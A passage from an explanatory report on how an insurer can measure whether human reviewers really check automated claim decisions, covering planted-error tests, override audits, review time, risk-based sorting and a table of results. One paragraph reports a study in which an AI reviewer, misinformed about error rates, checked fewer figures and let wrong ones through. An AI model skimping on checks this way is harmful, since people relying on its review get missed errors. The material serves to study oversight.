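Recording a first answer also changes the work it is meant to measure, so the insurer should do it only for a random subset. There is no professional standard to compare the results with, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people.

### Step 7: Check whether the overrides are right

At a false-rejection rate of 2 percent, the insurer's reviewers reverse 396 of the 19,800 correct recommendations each month. They also reverse 124 of the 200 wrong ones, which makes 520 overrides. If an auditor has a random sample of 100 overrides judged, about 24 should turn out to be right. The auditor should mix the sample with claims where the reviewers accepted the recommendation, so that the judges can't tell which ones were overridden.

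The software alone would make 200 wrong decisions a month. After review there are 472, made up of the 76 errors that reviewers missed and the 396 they introduced. The insurer would make fewer mistakes without the review. A planted-error test alone would have made the review look reasonably successful, because reviewers catch most of the software's errors. Comparing the totals treats a wrong payment and a wrong refusal as equally bad, which the insurer may not accept.

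The insurer could send each override to a second person before it takes effect. The 520 extra checks would take 52 hours a month, at six minutes each. If the second person always decided correctly, only the 76 missed errors would remain.

### How the measurements go wrong

Managers who worry about a high approval rate may set a quota for overrides. If the insurer required reviewers to reverse 5 percent of recommendations, they would have to make 1,000 reversals a month. Since only 200 recommendations are wrong, at least 800 of those reversals would be mistakes.

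Requiring a written reason only for overrides has the opposite effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also asking for reasons for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements. Even at 30 seconds a claim, writing reasons for all 20,000 decisions would take 167 hours, so the insurer might ask for them only on a random sample. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that reviewers write the reasons in their own words, which makes it harder to pass off the software's summary as a judgement.

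Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, for example by noticing that the invented claimants have no earlier policies, or they may warn each other when a test begins. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. If reviewers catch far more planted errors than real ones from the blind sample, the test may be overstating detection, though it may take a year of samples to collect enough real errors to compare.

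Planting too many errors can also make reviewers more alert than usual. The insurer's 100 planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 1 to about 1.5 percent, but 1,000 would raise it to nearly 6 percent. Lijo found that AI reviewers also check more when they expect more errors. When he told an AI reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The insurer can limit this problem by planting a few errors each month for a long time. If it plants them permanently, the extra alertness becomes a benefit.

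A planted error that escapes the test could do harm. If the insurer planted a wrong refusal in a live claim, the claimant might not get their money. The insurer should use altered copies of closed claims, block any payment or letter that results from them, and account for every planted error at the end of each day.

Finally, a log of every click and second lets managers monitor their staff. If they use it for discipline, reviewers will learn to open every receipt and leave it on the screen, which will improve the figures without improving the review. The insurer should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when, and should report results for the team rather than for individuals. Some accountability may still be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Reviewers at Cigna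 and TikTok also had to account for their work, but largely for their speed.

### What to do about poor results

The insurer's reviewers need six minutes a claim and have 2.4, so more effort alone will not solve their problem. The insurer could have them review only the 8,000 riskiest claims, for six minutes each. If reviewers with that much time catch 80 percent of errors, those claims would have to contain 155 errors for reviewers to catch as many as the present 124. The sorting would therefore have to put at least 78 percent of all errors into 40 percent of the claims. If the insurer chose the 8,000 at random, reviewers would catch only about 64 errors.

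Sorting can work much better for one system than for another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To make 76 percent of results reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's, probably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance. The insurer should therefore test its sorting and keep sampling the claims that nobody reviews. It should also consider how much harm an error would do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending irreversible or unfamiliar ones to a person.

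Sorting may also make the job more bearable. The workshop participants who checked AI-graded tests for Faas and colleagues found it more rewarding to focus on borderline answers than to check every answer.

Reviewers could also make fewer, larger decisions. If 3,000 claims depend on whether the policy covers the same airline strike, a reviewer could spend a whole day on that question and apply the answer to all of them. Reviewing the claims separately at 2.4 minutes each would take 120 hours. One wrong answer would then affect 3,000 people, so a second reviewer should decide the question independently.

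A minimum review time works only if the insurer also cuts the number of claims or hires more people. With a five-minute minimum, the team could finish 9,600 claims a month, leaving 10,400 unfinished after the first month. A minimum time also doesn't ensure that reviewers read the claims. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget, which is better because it obliges the organisation to pay for the time before it promises the review.

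If none of this works, the insurer can stop claiming that a person reviews every decision. Its decisions may already be solely automated in law. In recruitment, the ICO has said that decisions are solely automated when a manager rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates whom software has marked "red". The insurer would have to follow the rules for automated decisions, but it could use the 800 hours for appeals, enough to give 1,600 claimants half an hour each. Where the law requires a person to decide, the insurer would have to fix the review or stop using the software.

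### Figures to publish

*READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI agents before businesses deploy them. It treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or openly assume, and reports it with the amount of review needed and the cost. The insurer could do the same in a short table. If the insurer published only its 97.4 percent approval rate, the public might conclude that all was well.

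| Figure | The insurer's result |
|---|---:|
| Outputs that a person reviews | 100% |
| Time available per item / time a careful check takes | 2.4 / 6 minutes |
| Decisions made after opening the main evidence | 70% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 62% (52–71%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2% |
| Overrides that were right, in a sample of 100 | 24% (17–33%) |
| Correct switches / correct refusals | 80% / 75% |
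| Wrong decisions before review / after review | 1% / 2.4% |
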